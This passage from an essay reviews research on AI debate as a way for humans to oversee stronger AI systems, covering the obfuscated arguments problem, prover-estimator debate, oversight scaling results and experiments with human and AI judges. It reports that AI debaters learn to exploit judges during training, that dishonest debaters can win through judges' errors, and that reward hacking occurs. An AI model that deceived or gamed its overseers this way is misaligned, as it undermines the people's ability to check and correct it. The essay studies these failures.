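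Outsiders have made progress when they tried, which supports AISI's claim. Three theorists at Berkeley and the University of Texas found and fixed the error in the main theorem of prover-estimator debate. Guan and Hou, who tested the protocol, list addresses at Harvard College, the university's undergraduate school. If two people at an undergraduate college were the first to test it, few others can have been working on it.

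The most obvious gap was in experiments with people. Barnes pointed out in 2021 that nobody had systematically tested her team's finding. Four years later, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement, she still thought it plausible that her method for building obfuscated arguments doesn't work for every claim. The physics debates needed only people, a book of puzzles and a website, so a shortage of good AI models can't explain why this question stayed open.

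### Four and a half years on one problem

Barnes and Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem in December 2020. Prover-estimator debate, the first protocol from these teams to address it directly, appeared in June 2025, 54 months later.

The OpenAI team had fixed its earlier problems much faster, and the 2020 write-up lists at least six of them. Irving described a quick cycle in which Barnes found flaws and fixed them, until the team reached obfuscated arguments and "stuck on that one". Much the same small group had worked on all of these problems, so the last one seems to have been harder.

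Judging by publications, few people worked on the obfuscated arguments problem afterward. Christiano looked for ways to learn what a model knows without relying on debates. In 2023, Chen and colleagues studied how players could learn good strategies in games like debate, which is a different question. That November, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published doubly-efficient debate, which avoids the problem by making one debater write out the whole argument.

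The same team's next step, described in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, was to work out what this costs. A trained AI system may know shortcuts, meaning answers it can give at once but that a person would need many steps to check. Suppose its solution takes $T$ steps and each step expands into $C$ steps that people can judge. The full argument then has

$$T \times C$$

steps. In a debate with two levels, Alice writes out only her $T$ steps, Bob picks one, and she expands that one. Together they go through

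$$T + C$$

steps. If both numbers are 1,000, this reduces a million steps to 2,000. But if exactly one of Alice's 1,000 steps is wrong and neither debater knows which, Bob can't choose the right one to expand. He has to check them all, and the debate is back to a million steps.

The team considered letting Bob test Alice on a similar problem that he had constructed so that he secretly knew the answer. In Barnes and Christiano's example, the liar, here Alice, claims that the large number RSA-2048 has no prime factor in certain ranges. Bob could multiply two large primes of his own choosing and ask Alice which range contains a factor of the result. If she can't tell, the judge has no reason to trust her about RSA-2048 either. The team found that this approach works in some cases but not in others.

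Prover-estimator debate instead has Bob state probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say their proof uses outcome indistinguishability, a concept that Dwork and others introduced in 2021. It means roughly that Alice can't tell Bob's probabilities from the truth. So one of the main mathematical tools had existed for about four years when the protocol came out.

Would more people have shortened the wait? Of the 54 months, 35 passed before the doubly-efficient paper and 19 after it. Suppose the first period was time spent waiting for someone to take up the problem, and that it would have shrunk in proportion to the number of theorists. Suppose also that nobody could have sped up the last 19 months. Then ten times as many theorists would have needed

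$$\frac{35}{10} + 19 = 22.5 \text{ months}$$

instead of 54. This is only a rough illustration. The team started work on its 2023 paper some time before publishing it, and faster theorists might have had to wait for the 2021 concept. On the other hand, a larger group might also have shortened the last 19 months.

More people would have reached a partial solution sooner, but it is much less clear that they would have found a complete one by now. Barnes thinks prover-estimator debate solves the easier half of the problem, and Irving said in 2026 that there was still no good solution.

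### Did the problem scare people off?

In the discussion of the Superalignment plan, one reader said that interest in debate and amplification outside OpenAI seemed to have fallen since the obfuscated arguments write-up, and asked whether the write-up was the reason.

Leike replied, "I don't really understand why many people updated so heavily" on the problem. He thought there had never been good reason to believe that debate, amplification or recursive reward modeling would keep working indefinitely. He also didn't expect obfuscated arguments to be a big obstacle any time soon for supervising AI systems that do alignment research, the task he cared about most. He said many people at DeepMind and Anthropic remained optimistic about versions of debate, and that people who had recently worked on it had mostly not posted on the forums where the reader was looking.

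Christiano took the problem more seriously. He thought debate and amplification were unlikely to scale indefinitely without major conceptual progress, in large part because of obfuscated arguments. But he saw little sign yet that these arguments were a practical problem for modestly superhuman systems, and he doubted that they much influenced most people's choice of research.

Leike needed oversight good enough for an automated researcher of roughly human ability, which would then help with the harder cases. Christiano wanted a method that would keep working beyond that point, so a problem that is fatal to his plan can be tolerable for Leike's. Leike was also defending a plan that relied heavily on oversight, which is a reason to treat his reassurance with some caution. Still, if he was right, part of the staff shortage came from researchers giving up on debate too early.

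The reader suggested another possible reason, that people outside the companies left debate to OpenAI and DeepMind so they could work on more neglected ideas. Christiano thought this made sense, because the research benefits from large models. But theory doesn't need large models, and Irving told 80,000 Hours that the companies "just aren't doing any theory hardly at all". So outsiders may have left debate to companies that were mostly ignoring the theory, which outsiders could have done. Brown-Cohen and Piliouras, who developed their protocols at DeepMind, are exceptions.

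Some skeptics think debate deserved less attention anyway. One critic argued in another online discussion that debate might work long enough to help people find a solution to alignment, but could hardly be the solution itself. Training can reward a debater for honest answers without making honesty its goal, and its only goal may still be to win. Buhl and colleagues partly accept this, since their safety case relies on continued training during deployment as well as on debate. If the critic is right, the small field may have been about the right size.

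### Obstacles outside the original teams

If the problem is hard, separate teams should keep running into the same obstacles. Irving and Leike had each worked in several of the teams behind the early research, so those teams weren't very separate. Studies by other researchers are a better test.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how well oversight works as the gap in ability between a weaker overseer and a stronger system grows. They modeled oversight as a game between the two and gave both players Elo ratings. In their model, a player's skill at the game stays flat while the player is too weak to play properly, rises with its general ability, and levels off once it has mastered the game. They fitted this model to four games, including debate.

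They then studied a chain in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next. When the final system's general rating was 400 points above the first overseer's, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% of the time in the other three games, which involved hidden roles, code with a back door, and war games. For comparison, a chess player rated 400 points below an opponent should score about 9%.

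Debate did much better than the other games, but it still failed nearly half the time. If developers had to cross two such gaps in a row, with the same independent odds each time, they would succeed in only

$$0.517^2 \approx 0.27$$

or 27% of cases. That is optimistic, because Engels and colleagues found that the rates fall further as the systems get stronger. All this extrapolates from simple games, though, and better debate rules could change the numbers.

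Experiments with judges have given mixed results. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested how accurately people with mainstream or skeptical views judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%. AI judges role-playing people with these views were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

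*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), by a largely Argentine group, found nearly the opposite about AI judges. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, and had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for them in three turns each. Judges picked a statement before the debate and again afterward. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

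| Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, after hearing one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, after a debate and a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The GPT-5.2 and Claude figures come from tests where the researchers gave the models no starting belief. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 was not quite statistically significant, but in most other settings AI judges gained little from debate either. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is a viable path to human oversight. That seems generous, because guessing would score 50%, and 57.6% is low for people who have just heard the case for the truth. The researchers also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that gain was not statistically significant.

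Some judges worked in panels. In panels of similar judges, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it, even when the lone judge who was right had been more confident. In diverse panels, the reverse happened. This is relevant to Voudouris and colleagues' proposal to use diverse juries, which they suggested after showing in theory that a dishonest debater can win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors. For AI judges, though, none of the group methods that Carro and colleagues tried significantly raised accuracy, even with more judges.

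It is unclear why AI judges did better than people in one study and gained so little in the other. The models' training data may have included a lot about COVID-19. The Argentine group also tested the judges' beliefs differently.

Other studies from 2026 tested when debate helps. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses subjects where researchers can check the answers to test whether a weaker judge is more accurate with a critic than with an adviser or the answer alone. According to Kenton and colleagues, Elasky and colleagues found that debate without training helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Gould and colleagues found that adding a critic improved accuracy, but that selecting the critic's most effective arguments, a simpler substitute for training, added little.

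Two obstacles recur in debate research. Judges often gain little from a debate when the debaters have no hidden text to quote, and debaters learn to exploit the judge during training. Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind, Wells and colleagues, and Guan and Hou all encountered this exploitation. More staff at any one of these teams would not have made the judges harder to fool.

More staff could at least settle some disagreements, such as whether debate training reduces reward hacking or makes it worse. Kenton and colleagues found a reduction. They point out that the model Wells and colleagues used could already solve most of its mathematics problems before training, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its hidden reasoning to 768 tokens, or word fragments. Repeating one team's experiment with the other team's model and problems would show whether that explains the different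 results.

None of these results bears directly on obfuscated arguments. Such arguments need long debates to develop, and current models lose accuracy after a couple of turns. AI debaters may therefore still run into the problem that stopped the human debates in 2020.

### Better models and commercial need

Debate experiments have followed improvements in models quite closely. In 2018 AI debaters could only point at pixels. By 2024 they could help a judge answer questions about a story, and at least seven experiments on debate or debate training came out in 2026. Christiano said his main regret was working on these methods too early, with GPT-3. Leike gave a similar account of the quiet years, saying that OpenAI had tried going beyond written critiques in the early days of GPT-4, but models weren't good enough. He also said that few people wanted to run more toy experiments or more debates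 between humans.

Timing helps explain why the experiments progressed slowly, but not why so little theoretical work was done. A mathematician could have worked on obfuscated arguments in 2021 without any language model. The companies' incentives explain this gap better. Irving thinks they have learned from decades of machine learning that experiments work, and every new success confirms it. They get "all of the dopamine hits" from experiments and have little reason to fund proofs about systems that don't exist yet. He thinks they might be right, but wants someone to bet on theory.

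Incentives could keep debate out of production even if researchers solve its remaining problems. Irving expects that the alignment methods that work may be slower and more expensive than the ones that don't. He said a company might accept methods 2 to 10 times slower during a temporary pause in AI development. A company racing its competitors would find them much harder to accept, though he thinks even a little government pressure might be enough to change that. AI feedback didn't face this obstacle because it was cheaper than the human feedback it replaced.

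### Why the causes are hard to separate

The staffing estimate above treats the 35 months before the 2023 paper as a shortage of people, but the problem's difficulty may have caused that shortage. Barnes and Christiano stopped running debates because they were stuck, and newcomers who read their write-up may have chosen more promising work. Christiano doubted that this happened much, but nobody has surveyed the people who stayed away. If it did happen, some of the delay attributed to thin staffing was due to the problem's difficulty.

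Departures unrelated to the research would be better evidence of whether turnover slows it. Irving's move from AISI in 2026 comes close, since he left for family reasons. If AISI's debate research now stops, the difficulty of that research can't be the reason he left. But several colleagues joined him at Resolution, so any slowdown would also reflect a new nonprofit hiring much of a team at once. It is too early to see the effect on either organization's publications.

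The breakup of the Superalignment team also began outside research, with the attempt to remove Sam Altman. By outside estimates, fewer people worked on weak-to-strong generalization the next year. But the team had also been short of chips, so the sudden loss of staff may not fully explain any slowdown.

Measuring the effect of turnover properly would require a second field with an equally hard problem, equally good models and the same commercial demand, but whose researchers had stayed. Interpretability had more people, but it isn't a suitable comparison because its researchers could study any existing network, while debate researchers had to wait for models that could argue.

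The closest comparison within one company is at DeepMind, where work on recursive reward modeling seems to have ended after Leike left in 2021, but work on debate continued after Irving left in 2024. By 2024, DeepMind had more people who could take over and much better models to experiment on, and either could explain why the debate work continued.
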